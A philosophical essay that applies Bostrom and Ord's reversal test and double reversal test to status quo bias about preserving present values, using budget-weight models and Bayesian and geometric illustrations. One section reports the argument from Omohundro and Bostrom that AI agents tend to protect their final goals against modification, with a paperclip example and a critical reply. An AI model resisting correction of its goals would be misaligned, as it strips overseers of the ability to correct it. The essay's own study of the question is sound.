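# Status quo bias, the reversal test and the wish to preserve present values

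## Status quo bias, the reversal test and the wish to keep values as they are

Value preservation is the aim of keeping future values close to present ones. People seldom state it as a doctrine, but it shows in how they view the past and the future. Few would want to return to the values of 1700, when European ships carried slaves across the Atlantic and English law gave a husband most of his wife's property. Yet many of the same people are uneasy about the values of 2400, and would count it as bad news if their descendants cared about things that seem strange or repellent now. Together, these reactions imply that the best values in history are found within one's own lifetime. Someone living in 1700 could have felt the same unease about the values of earlier and later centuries.

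We need no exotic assumption to expect the world of 2400 to seem strange. According to the essay *The future of values*, if things go on as they have for some thousands of years, people now alive should differ from their remote descendants about as much as they differ from their remote ancestors. Big Think's *Why Future Generations May Consider Us Barbaric* lists practices, such as factory farming and the stockpiling of nuclear weapons, that those descendants may condemn much as people today condemn child labour and bear baiting. Readers who already have doubts about factory farming will not mind that verdict. People are mostly uneasy about changes whose grounds nobody can yet see.

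This pattern could be either a prejudice in favour of whatever happens to exist or a defensible position. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a way to pose this kind of question about human enhancement, and their reasoning is general enough to try on values.

### What there is to preserve, and three ways of wanting it

A person's values are the things she cares about for their own sake and by which she ranks outcomes. A magistrate in 1700 who wanted witches hanged because he believed they killed children with curses may have cared about children exactly as a modern parent does, but he was wrong about curses. Some of the difference between 1700 and today comes from factual mistakes like this, and nobody needs to protect values from the correction of such mistakes. The puzzle concerns the remaining differences in how much weight people give to strangers compared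 with kin, honour compared with comfort, and animals compared with people.

People who want to preserve values may want different things. Some want all change to stop, so that people in 2400 care about exactly what people care about now, in the same proportions. Others object only to drift, meaning random change whose direction has no connection with what is better. *The future of values* describes some of the ways drift could happen. Even if parents could choose children who matched their own values perfectly, the mix of values would shift over the generations because some people would have more children than others, and genetic engineering aimed at something else might alter values as a by-product. Someone who dislikes drift can still welcome guided change, which tends towards what people would endorse after informed reflection. A third group would accept both kinds of change as long as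 the values of 2400 were still recognisably related to today's.

Suppose that two centuries of careful argument and better biology lead people to give great weight to the suffering of insects. Anyone who wants no change at all must object. The opponent of drift has no complaint, since evidence and argument caused the change. The person who cares about distance will object if concern for insects crowds out much of what people now care about. Suppose instead that a society comes to care slightly more about honour and slightly less about comfort merely because fashions change. The opponent of drift objects to this, but the person who cares about distance does not mind.

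These people are not equally open to suspicion of status quo bias. Those who want no change at all come closest to claiming that present values are better than any slightly different ones. Those who oppose drift object to the way values change, and they may think present values quite poor.

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate or irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, so by their definition the bias is never justified. Other writers leave open whether it can be. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) describe a tendency to stick with the existing option more often than the standard model of rational choice predicts, and their experiments supported this. They deny that the tendency is like an arithmetic error, which people recognise and correct once someone points it out. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality,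 and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) defines the bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and argues that this disposition is sometimes fully rational.

One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's examples shows why the choice of definition matters. The West German government had to move a small town to mine the lignite underneath it, and planners suggested scores of layouts for the new site in a similar valley nearby. The townspeople chose one very like the winding plan of the old town, which had grown up over centuries without design. Samuelson and Zeckhauser see this as status quo bias, and suspect that the townspeople would have chosen any layout if the old town had had it for centuries. One could also say that the townspeople wanted to keep the town they had. On Nebel's definition, both descriptions may be true. On Bostrom and Ord's, the preference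 is a bias only if it was unjustified, and somebody has to show that it was. Their stricter definition suits the dispute over values, because that dispute is about whether the preference for present values is unjustified.

### The reversal test

It is hard to show that status quo bias is affecting someone's judgement of a large social change. Bostrom and Ord point out that nobody can calculate the long-run consequences of such a change, and that even a person who somehow knew them all might be unable to tell whether they were good on balance. People then have to rely on intuition, which can be biased. Opponents of a change can be accused of attachment to the old, but its supporters can also be accused of attachment to the new. Bostrom and Ord wanted a procedure for deciding between such conflicting intuitions.

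Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Suppose that a medically safe and affordable technique could raise it. Many people think the result would be worse than the present, because smarter people might get bored sooner, compete harder, invent more destructive weapons or oppress those who went without. Bostrom and Ord then ask whether it would be good to *lower* intelligence by an equally safe method. They expect that the great majority of those who reject the increase will also reject the decrease. People who reject both are claiming, perhaps without noticing, that present intelligence is at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse. They should be able to explain why the optimum is at that level. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect that they favoured the present level because it is what we already have.

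The general procedure follows the same steps:

1. Take a change in some parameter that seems to have bad consequences overall.
2. Consider a change in the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If that seems bad too, explain why no change in the parameter can improve on the present position.
4. If no explanation is forthcoming, suspect status quo bias.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions gives a more everyday example. People who oppose raising a speed limit from 60 to 70 miles an hour, and also oppose cutting it to 50, should explain what is so good about 60. The blog's author admits that asking people to justify their beliefs sounds banal, but the reversal test changes who has to do the justifying. Normally the person proposing a reform bears the burden of proof. Once the reformer has offered some reason and opponents have rejected changes in both directions, the burden passes to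 the opponents.

The reversal test does not challenge someone who opposes a change in one direction but accepts a change in the other. Michael Sandel, a critic of genetic enhancement, seems to hold that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now, and Bostrom and Ord grant that his view may pass the test. They are more critical of the US President's Council on Bioethics. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council expressed misgivings about longer lives and wondered whether lifespans had already grown too long, but said it did not want to shorten them. It also denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but did not say whether a longer or shorter one would be better.

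The reversal test applies to values in the same way. Someone who wants to restore the morals of 1700 passes it, and so does someone who is eager for the morals of 2400. Their views may be dreadful, but neither claims that the best values are the ones people happen to hold now. Someone who rejects both changes needs to explain why present values are better than either alternative.

### Why the burden falls on the defender

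Bostrom and Ord's reason is that local optima are rare. Let *f(x)* measure how good the consequences for society would be with the parameter at *x*, and suppose its graph is a smooth curve with a few peaks and long slopes between them. Wherever the slope *f′(x)* is positive, a small enough increase in *x* makes things better, and wherever it is negative, a small enough decrease does. Small steps in both directions can make things worse only where the slope is exactly zero, and on a typical curve such points are a tiny part of the scale. It would be a coincidence if the actual position were one of them.

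It would not be a coincidence if something had pushed the position there. The argument is about what is plausible before anyone has looked at the particular case, so a good explanation overturns it. Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of answer: evolutionary adaptation, transition costs, risk, and an ethics that counts only benefits to people who will exist anyway. They accept that defenders of the status quo can often meet the challenge.

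Nebel treats failing the test as fallible evidence of status quo bias, neither necessary nor sufficient for it. That seems right, because a person can have a good reason and be bad at stating it. He also restates the test to cover preferences in general, where Bostrom and Ord had confined it to judgements about consequences. Value preservation needs the wider version because the wish to preserve values is often a preference about the future rather than a forecast.

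Nebel offers another sign of status quo bias, which is that someone would drop the preference on learning that the favoured option is not the status quo. Suppose a person who defends the present average level of intelligence learns that the surveys were wrong and the true average is much higher than he thought. If he promptly switched to defending the higher figure, his earlier reasons for preferring the lower one would seem weak.

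### Small steps and large ones

In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord add a qualification that matters more for values than for their own case. The reversal test tends to give a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, because it is more plausible that a wide interval contains a local optimum than that a narrow one does. A cook who refuses to use either a pinch more salt or a pinch less is claiming that the soup is exactly right, but one who refuses both a cupful and none at all is claiming only that the current amount is better than either extreme.

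A toy calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the parameter runs from 0 to 100, with one best point near the middle, and things get worse at the same steady rate on either side of it. A step of size *h* up and a step of size *h* down both make things worse only if the starting position is within *h*/2 of the best point. From anywhere further out, one of the steps ends closer to the best point. The starting position must therefore fall within a stretch *h* units long. A position picked at random has a 1% chance of doing so for steps of 1, and a 30% chance for steps of 30.

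The puzzle as stated is a poor case for the reversal test because 1700 and 2400 are both more than three centuries away. Someone can prefer today's values to those of both dates and still think the best values lie some decades off, perhaps in 1990 or 2080. The wish to keep today's values is harder to defend when the proposed changes are small. Would things go better if people gave slightly more weight to the interests of animals, or slightly less? The same question applies to loyalty to family and the claims of people not yet born. A person who answers that every one of these weights is already right is claiming the cook's precision about each of them.

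The wish to keep change within some distance of present values is easier to defend than the wish to stop change altogether, because it would be much less of a coincidence if the best values lay somewhere in a broad band around the present than if they lay exactly here. But defenders of this view still have to explain why the band should be centred on the present. Someone in 1700 who drew a band of the same width around his own values might well have excluded ours.

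### The double reversal test

A defender of the status quo can reply to the simple test that any change, in either direction, is burdensome or dangerous. Partly to answer such replies, Bostrom and Ord extended their test with a story about a poisoned water supply.

A hazardous chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. They do, and intelligence stays where it was. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. Because the therapy is permanent, intelligence will rise above its original level as people recover. Should they prevent this, for example by poisoning the water again or undergoing brain surgery?

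Bostrom and Ord think that would be absurd. But if people leave the water alone, they end up in the same condition as if the water had always been clean and they had taken the therapy. So anyone who is content to let intelligence rise at the end has, as far as consequences go, a strong prima facie reason to favour raising it in the first place.

The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of the parameter and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. In ordinary life the two usually coincide, so it is hard to tell which one a person is attached to. In the story, keeping the level requires action both when the poison arrives and when it leaves. People who cared about the level itself would act both times, and people who cared about not intervening would never have taken the therapy. Most of us would act the first time and refuse to act the second. *Philosophical Disquisitions*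 takes this switching between meanings to suggest that the attachment to the status quo is unprincipled. The simplest preference that fits both choices is a preference for more intelligence over less.

The story also includes the burdens of adjustment. A population that lets its intelligence rise will have to rewrite its school curricula and accept any risks of higher intelligence, just as it would after a direct enhancement. Someone who judges, all things considered, that the population should not re-poison the water has already weighed those burdens and accepted them. Bostrom and Ord consider a remaining difference, that people in the story have had years to get used to the therapy, but they doubt that it could matter enough to decide the case.

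The reversal test sometimes supports keeping things as they are. Bostrom and Ord describe a hypothetical intervention that would make everybody four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles are made for people's present height, and being taller has no obvious benefit that would justify the expense of changing them. If people had been taking growth hormone to prevent a general loss of height, they might sensibly stop once the threat had passed. In this case, people care about keeping the present level and can explain why.

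In another footnote, Bostrom and Ord imagine the poisoning happening repeatedly. Each time, a therapy makes up for the loss and the poison later disappears, so average ability ends up far above today's level. They ask at what point anyone should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. By dividing a large change into many small ones, this argument partly makes up for the simple test's inability to judge large changes. It works only if the people at each stage judge by the same standards as those before them.

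### What the test needs in order to work

Bostrom and Ord write that the heuristic applies in principle to evaluating the consequences of changing any continuous parameter, though they expect its usefulness to vary from case to case. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that it is useful in fewer cases than they recognise, and that their account of the burden of proof needs clarifying. The heuristic is useful for values only if they meet three conditions that intelligence and speed limits meet more or less automatically.

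The reversal test requires, among other things, a scale. A society's values as a whole do not form one, but particular values do come in degrees. For example, a society can give more or less weight to the welfare of foreigners relative to that of its own citizens, and one can apply the test to that weight alone, then to the next. Bostrom and Ord similarly treat intelligence as a single quantity for simplicity, but note that their argument would apply equally to memory, verbal fluency or musical talent taken separately.

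The two proposals also have to lie in opposite directions from the present on the scale. Choosing a past date and a future date does not guarantee this. People in 2400 might care more about family honour than people do now, as many did in 1700. Both dates would then lie on the same side of the present, and a person who disliked both would have rejected only a greater concern for honour. He could still think that a little less would be an improvement. The puzzle about 1700 and 2400 therefore has to be restated for each value separately before anyone can use it to accuse somebody of bias.

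Finally, the standard of judgement has to stay fixed while the thing judged varies. The reasoning about slopes and peaks assumes a single curve *f* that ranks every position on the scale. Speed limits meet this condition, because a driver cares about arriving alive and on time whether the sign reads 50 or 70. Intelligence meets it less clearly. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level, and note that the tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Creatures with the minds to enjoy these things consider them great goods. It is harder to say whether the tribe would have wanted them, although it would presumably have seen the point of curing diseases.

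The difficulty is greater with a related heuristic, which the EA Forum distinguishes from Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. This heuristic swaps the two options, so that the change becomes the status quo. A woman who is deciding whether to move to a new city imagines that she already lives there, and asks whether she would move to her actual city. She can want the same things from a city in both situations. But if she imagines that she was born in 2400, with the values of that time, and is offered the values of today, the swap also changes the values she uses to judge the offer.

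Nebel discusses a version of this problem that arises within a single life. He compares being a decent philosopher with being a great basketball player, and notes that the athletic life would require more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy than he has. He then asks which point of view should be used to judge which life is better for him. He is inclined to let his actual attitudes count.

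While discussing equality, Bostrom and Ord came across a standard that settles the result of the reversal test in advance. The standard is to judge changes in a person's abilities only by their effect on how equal the society is. If his welfare is exactly average, raising his abilities puts him above the average and lowering them puts him below it. Both changes reduce equality, so his present position is a local optimum wherever the average happens to lie, and a person who rejects both changes for that reason shows no bias.

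Closeness to present values would be another standard of this kind. Few people would admit to using it, and most would say they judge a change in values by whether it leads to, say, more kindness or more freedom. But kindness and freedom are also values that may change, as may the weight people give to each. This leaves open whether there is a single curve, on which present values could lie on a slope, or whether every set of values has its own curve and lies at the top of it.

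## What the test shows when the thing changed is the standard of judgement

If people judge the future by how well its inhabitants' values would serve the values they themselves hold now, then every set of values lies at the top of its own curve.

We can represent a person's values as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. One number is the weight she gives to the interests of animals relative to those of people, and another is the weight she gives to strangers relative to kin. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses 26 such numbers in a model of moral change. Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, three mark a point in a room, and longer lists work the same way. A change in values is then a move from one point to another, and the wish to preserve values is a wish that future people stay near a certain point.

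Suppose that people always choose the available option that is best by their own values. A judge compares two future societies, one with her values and one with different values. The society that shares her values will choose the outcome she would have chosen. The other can at best choose an outcome she likes equally well, and will usually choose one she ranks lower. So whatever her values are, she will judge that no society does better than one that shares them.

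In an invented example, a society divides a fixed budget between people and animals. A judge who gives animals a weight of 0.3 and people a weight of 0.7 scores the result by the formula A^0.3 × P^0.7, where A and P are the shares of the budget that go to animals and people. With this formula, extra spending on either cause does less and less good. A society scores highest by its own weights when its spending shares equal those weights, so a society that gives animals a weight of 0.4 spends 40% of its budget on them. The table shows how two judges would score six such societies.

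| Weight the society gives to animals | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a judge at 0.3 | 0.528 | 0.543 | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.452 | 0.387 |
| Score from a judge at 0.6 | 0.348 | 0.421 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.499 |

Each judge gives the highest score to the society that shares his weight, and the scores fall on both sides of it. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the two judges have no common unit. Bostrom and Ord rest the burden of proof on the coincidence that would be needed for the status quo to be the best point. These judges need no such coincidence, because each would score his own position highest wherever it was.

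The curve is nearly flat around its peak, though. For the judge at 0.3, a society at 0.4 scores about 2% less than his own, and a society at 0.31 only about 0.02% less. He therefore has a reason to reject even the smallest change in values, but a very weak one. If the thought of descendants with slightly different values appals him, something else must explain his reaction.

The result depends on people acting on their values. If they spent only half as much on animals as their weights implied, the judge at 0.3 would prefer a society at 0.6, because that society would spend 30%. A parent reasons in the same way when they preach perfect honesty in the hope that their child will be ordinarily honest.

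The result also depends on the judge using her own standard throughout. If she instead scored each society by its inhabitants' standard, she would give a perfect 1 both to a society that cared only about animals and spent everything on them and to one that cared only about people and did the same for them. This method favours whatever values are easiest to satisfy, so a high score for the society of 2400 would reassure few people who worry about that future.

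### Why an agent has reason to keep its goals

The best-known argument of this kind concerns artificial intelligence. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost any self-improving system would protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, from modification. In a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a random mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would then work against everything it had originally wanted. Such an agent would have to be very careful about altering itself, because an accidental change in its goals could spoil all its future behaviour.

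In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity". An agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to act on them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This reason applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will drop a subgoal as soon as it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals.

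*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If someone proposed that it protect ecosystems instead, the machine would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, and keep the one it has. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) contains a similar case, with making thumbtacks as the alternative, and makes the general point that an agent needs some criterion to compare two final goals. The obvious criterion is the goal it already has. A person judging the values of the year 2400 is in much the same position.

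Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions, in which an agent might change its own goals. If storing its utility function takes up a lot of memory, it might delete parts that it never expects to use. It might also adopt a taste for revenge and let others see it, because enemies are less likely to attack an agent that will retaliate even when doing so harms it. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. In all these cases, the agent changes its goals to get something it already wants, so it is still judging the change by its old standard, as the parent who preaches perfect honesty does.

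Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, and suggests this may be because they do not know exactly what those values are. The argument about the two judges applies to real people only as far as they know what they value and judge the future by it.

Some philosophers reject the claim that rational agents tend to keep their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that instrumental rationality is about taking the means to the goals one has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it is not a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has. They allow that an agent might have another kind of reason to keep its goals, for example if it believes that some outcome is wrong and that changing its goals would later lead it to cause that outcome. But defenders of the claim cannot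 rely on such a belief, because their argument is supposed to work for agents with almost any goals.

If they are right, a person who lets his own values change is not necessarily irrational. The scores in the table still stand, because they describe how he judges the alternatives before he changes. The objection is also weaker when the values are other people's. A woman who wants her great-grandchildren to care about honesty will still want this after she has raised her own children. If she doesn't teach her children honesty, she neglects a means to a goal she has had all along.

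### How much a double rejection proves

We can use Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, to show how much evidential force the reversal test loses when the thing changed is the standard of judgement. The figures here are invented. Suppose that half of a group of 200 people have a status quo bias about human intelligence. 90% of the biased people reject both an increase and a decrease, and 5% of the unbiased people do so for a good reason. Then 90 biased people and 5 unbiased people reject both changes. If we know only that somebody is one of these 95, the chance that he is biased is 90 in 95, or about 95%, compared with 50% before we knew that he rejected both.

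Now suppose we ask 200 people, half of them biased, about changes to their own values, and all of them judge the future in the way described above. All 200 will reject change in both directions, whether or not they are biased. Learning that someone rejects both therefore leaves the probability that they are biased at 50%.

The test's usefulness depends on the ratio between the rates at which biased and unbiased people reject both changes. For intelligence the ratio is 90 to 5, or 18 to 1. For values it is 1 to 1, so a double rejection does not help us tell the two groups apart. Even if five of the 100 unbiased people were open to some change in their own values, a double rejection would raise the probability that someone is biased only to about 51%.

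None of this shows that anyone is free of bias. Someone who thought bias was 80% likely before applying the test should still think so afterwards, and there may be good grounds for starting that high. Bostrom and Ord take the experimental evidence of status quo bias in many kinds of choice as a reason to suspect it in ethical judgements too. That reason is as strong for judgements about changing values as it was for judgements about changing intelligence.

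Rejecting a change to one's values in both directions is not evidence that those values are good. A Spartan of the fifth century BC who admired courage and obedience above everything, and thought it right to keep the helots who farmed Spartan land in servitude, would have rejected a change that made Spartan values gentler or harsher. People with good values and people with terrible ones would both reject such changes, so nobody can use the test to find out which kind he has. Someone who defends present values because every change looks worse has explained why he prefers them, but has not given a Spartan, or anyone living in 2400, a reason to agree with him.

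In the model so far, nobody would welcome a change in their own values. Real people sometimes do, and many also have views about their society's values that their own values do not explain. In several such cases, the reversal test becomes informative again.

### People who wish they cared about other things

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A man who cares little about strangers may wish he cared more.

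Sometimes this is not a real exception. If the man already ranks outcomes as though strangers mattered a good deal, but finds it hard to feel or act accordingly, he has the values he wishes for. He wants his feelings to match them.

In other cases an agent does want different values. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goals include becoming the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. He also discusses people who decide to have a child and may expect to value it for its own sake, even though they do not much like children when they decide. He suggests that they may place a final value on becoming someone who cares about another person in that way, or that they may want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept that their goals will shift as part of it.

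Suppose a man gives strangers a weight of 0.2 and wishes it were 0.5. He would welcome a rise to 0.3 and regret a fall to 0.1, so he passes the reversal test as easily as someone who would like to be cleverer. If he says he wants to care more but objects to everything that would take him to 0.3, he needs to explain why, and status quo bias is one possible explanation.

His wish moves the peak to 0.5 but does not remove it. Once he gets there, he will object to changes in either direction, because the wish is one of the values he judges by. The same is true of someone who wants the values he would hold after learning more and thinking longer, except that he does not yet know where his peak is, so he has little basis for assuming that it is at his present values.

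### People who want their descendants to choose

A person may care how her descendants come by their values as well as what those values are. Suppose that the judge whose own weight is 0.3 adds 10% to the score of any society whose members have worked out their values for themselves. She then gives 0.584 to a society that has freely arrived at a weight of 0.4, and only 0.543 to one that had her own weight imposed on it. She prefers the free society as long as its weight is no higher than a little over 0.5. She gives her highest score, 0.597, to a society that freely arrives at her own weight.

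Someone like this can oppose a programme for changing people's values in either direction without thinking that present values are the best, because she objects to the programme itself. For the same reason, she would object to many programmes for preserving values, including some that would keep her descendants' values the same as hers.

But the reversal test also applies to her attitude to influence over descendants. Bostrom and Ord apply it to the complaint, which they trace to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas among others, that genetic intervention would be a form of tyranny of the living over the unborn. Parents already considerably influence what their children will be like, through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, the mother's diet and the children's upbringing. Anyone who thinks more influence would be bad should therefore say whether less would be good. Schools, churches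 and laws also influence what the next generation cares about. If a person objects to every new method of shaping values and also to giving up any of the old ones, a concern for freedom cannot be her whole reason, because that concern alone would lead her to want less influence than there is now.

One could go further and give the descendants' values some weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a similar approach to decisions within one life. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes his long deliberation over whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He suggests treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them and may give its own values a bit more weight, but it owes some weight to the selves who will live with the result. It may also owe something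 to past selves who made sacrifices. Adopting a child can therefore be rational even for someone who does not currently want one.

In the budget example, if a present self at 0.3 gets twice the weight of a future self at 0.6, the best division of the budget for the two together gives 40% to animals. Pettigrew acknowledges that his approach does not settle how much weight each self should get. Extending the approach from selves to generations strengthens the claim of those who come later, if anything, since someone who overrides her own future projects at least sacrifices something of her own. It also makes it harder to decide whose values to count. The descendants at 0.6 will exist only if society moves in that direction, so the judge has to choose which possible descendants to consult before she knows which ones there will be.

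### People whose values differ from the average

When people speak of preserving a society's values, they usually mean something like its average, and a person's own values may be far from that average. Suppose the average weight on animals is 0.3 and a particular woman's weight is 0.6. The lower row of the table gives her scores for society at different averages. She gives society as it is a score of 0.421. Her score would rise to 0.470 if the average rose to 0.4, and to 0.510 if it rose to 0.6, but would fall to 0.348 if the average fell to 0.2. So she should want the average to rise. If she wants it kept at 0.3, she is turning down an improvement by her own standard and should give a reason.

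She can reject a very large rise without inconsistency, because a society above about 0.85 would suit her less well than the present one. For moderate changes, though, the reversal test works much as it does when people are asked about intelligence. An unbiased person in her position would seldom reject both a moderate rise and a moderate fall, so if she rejected both, that would again be good evidence of bias.

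We can also check here for Nebel's other sign of status quo bias, which is that a person drops a preference on learning that its object is not the status quo. Suppose researchers find a mistake in the surveys and the average turns out to have been 0.4 all along. If the woman now wants it kept at 0.4, her preference has followed the status quo. We can't run this check as well on her own values, because if we ask her to imagine having had a weight of 0.4 herself, we are asking about someone who would have judged by that weight.

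She may well have a reason. For example, she might expect a campaign on behalf of animals to provoke a backlash that lowers the average. That would be a sensible worry, but it would give her no reason to regret a rise that happened without a campaign.

People's preference for their own values therefore gives very little support to preserving society's values. That preference should lead people who give a value more weight than average to want the average to rise, and people who give it less to want it to fall. Only those close to the average should want no change, and people who are close to it on one value will often be far from it on another. If half the population were close to the average on each of ten values, and the weights people gave to them varied independently, only about one person in a thousand would be close on all ten.

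Surveys could check whether people judge the future by their own values. If they do, their views on which way the average should move ought to depend on their own position. If most people wanted the average to stay the same regardless of their position, another explanation would be needed, and status quo bias would be an obvious candidate.

### Propaganda, schooling and the double reversal test

The double reversal test relied on a story in which it would be absurd to poison the water supply again to stop people from becoming more intelligent. In a parallel story about values, a government begins a propaganda campaign that would lower the average moral weight people give to animals from 0.3 to 0.2. Schools respond with lessons that raise it by 0.1, so the average stays at 0.3. Years later the propaganda ends. If the lessons continue, the average will rise to 0.4. Should the schools end the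 lessons?

A person whose own weight is 0.3 can sensibly say yes. The lessons were worth having while they prevented a fall to 0.2, which she would have scored at 0.528. Now they would take society past the average she prefers, lowering her score from 0.543 to 0.531. She wants the average to be 0.3, which is why she first supported the lessons and then opposed them. She is like the people in Bostrom and Ord's example who stop taking growth hormone once the threat to their height has passed.

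People who wanted to poison the water again would have to believe that recovering from brain damage makes things worse. They could defend this only by pointing to bad effects of higher intelligence, but they themselves did not think those effects were bad enough to welcome the original poisoning. The woman at 0.3 does not need to point to any such effects. She considers a society that gives animals more weight than she does somewhat worse simply because it spends its budget in a way she likes less.

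However, part of the absurdity in the water story comes from the method. Poisoning people is dreadful whatever the purpose, whereas schools routinely drop courses. To make the stories more alike, suppose that the lessons have a permanent effect, as the gene therapy did, and that only a revival of the propaganda could keep the average at 0.3. Many people at 0.3 would then refuse to act. But they might refuse because they do not want the government to lie to the public, so we could not infer that they would be glad to see the average reach 0.4.

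How the lessons worked also matters. If they taught pupils facts about what animals can feel, undoing their effect would make people more ignorant, which is uncomfortably close to putting the poison back. But if the lessons were slogans that cancelled out the government's, people would lose very little when both ended.

The double reversal test can still expose an inconsistency in someone's view. Suppose a man says 0.3 is exactly right, supports the lessons while the propaganda lasts, and sees no reason to drop them when it ends, even though dropping them would be easy and honest. He evidently does not mind a rise to 0.4. As with intelligence, he then has a prima facie reason to favour such lessons in a country that never had any propaganda.

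The answer can also depend on when people vote. If they vote as the propaganda ends, those at 0.3 may decide to drop the lessons. If they wait until the average has reached 0.4, most may think 0.4 is about right and oppose any return. In the water story, people would presumably approve of the recovery both before and after it.

As in Bostrom and Ord's series of poisonings, the steps can add up. If the propaganda and the lessons go through four such cycles, the average weight on animals climbs from 0.3 to 0.7. The people living at the time of each step would judge that it lowers the score by only about 2%, and they might reasonably decide it isn't worth resisting. But the people who lived before the first step would give a society at 0.7 a score of 0.387, which is 29% less than they would give their own, so they would have had good grounds for objecting to the series as a whole.

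## Random change and guided change when present values are imperfect

A person who judges every future society by her present values will always prefer one that shares them. But she may suspect that some of those values are mistaken. People who have changed their minds about how to treat prisoners or animals usually describe this as noticing something they had missed, rather than as a change of taste. Most would admit that they are probably still missing other things.

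Someone whose present values are imperfect can judge the future by her reflective values, the values she would hold after learning more and thinking longer. Unless her present values already match those, some change to them would be an improvement by that standard, and the reversal test can again help detect it.

### Reflective values as the standard

People cannot look up their reflective values, and it is unclear how far different people's would agree. cousin_it raised this problem in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Two questions about CEV that worry me*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should carry out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One argument for it was that the result should be much the same whether the AI starts from the values of Archimedes or of a 21st-century American.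 cousin_it thought this assumed that values had mostly progressed since Archimedes rather than drifted, and asked what evidence supported that assumption besides modern people's approval of modern values.

The commenter jimrandomh proposed that people should reject a value if it exists only because of historical accident and status quo bias, and if any society without it would reject it after hearing it explained. Another commenter, DanArmak, doubted that learning where a value came from has much effect. Many religious believers know that they would worship a different god if they had been raised from birth in another society, but knowing this doesn't make them less devout.

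If DanArmak is right, Archimedes and the American may have different reflective values. One person might even reach different conclusions depending on which arguments she heard first. But the reasoning that follows works for any judge who would reach reasonably settled conclusions and accepts that her present values differ from them, even if other people don't share her standard.

### Rejecting every change

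Suppose a judge's values consist of 26 weights, as in Schwitzgebel's model, and each weight is about 0.2 away from the value she would give it on reflection. Some are too high and some too low, and she does not know which. Somebody now presents her with 52 proposals, each of which would raise or lower one weight by 0.1.

For each weight, one of the two changes is an improvement. If she claims that all 52 changes would make things worse, she is wrong about 26 of them. She is like someone who admits that a clock is wrong but insists that moving the hands in either direction would make it less accurate.

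She can still reasonably refuse to make any of the changes blindly. Suppose the harm done by an error grows with its square. Moving a weight the right way reduces its error from 0.2 to 0.1 and the square from 0.04 to 0.01. Moving it the wrong way increases the error to 0.3 and the square to 0.09. The possible loss of 0.05 is larger than the possible gain of 0.03, so a change in a direction chosen by coin toss does more harm than good on average. The reversal test therefore refutes her claim that present values are best, but it does not oblige her to accept a change before she has some idea which direction is right.

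If each proposed change were 0.5 instead, she would be right to reject all 52, because even a change in the right direction would turn a weight that was 0.2 too low into one that was 0.3 too high.

### Why a random change usually makes things worse

If all 26 weights change at once, each rising or falling by 0.1 on a coin flip, about half will move the right way. That is not enough to reduce the total squared error, because a wrong move adds more error than a right move removes. For the total to fall, at least 17 of the 26 weights must move the right way, and the chance of that is about 8%.

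In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher worked out a general version of this argument for mutations. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016) explain in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* that Fisher described an organism by *n* traits, each with a best value, and treated a mutation as a random step in the space of traits. His model was not about moral change, and applying its geometry to values is only an illustration.

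Let *d* be the distance from present values to reflective values. With 26 errors of about 0.2, *d* is about 1. A change in values is a step of length *r* at some angle *θ* to the straight line that leads to the reflective values. By the law of cosines, the squared distance after the step is

d² + r² − 2dr cos θ.

This is smaller than d² only if cos *θ* is greater than r/(2d). When *n* is large and the direction is random, cos *θ* is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that the step helps is therefore about 1 − Φ(r√n/(2d)), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Hwang and colleagues give the same formula for mutations.

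The table shows the results for *d* = 1. The columns for 26 values use the approximation. With three values, every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so those figures are exact.

| Length of step | 26 values: random step helps | 26 values: it and its opposite both hurt | 3 values: random step helps | 3 values: it and its opposite both hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 20% | 47.5% | 5% |
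| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 37.5% | 25% |
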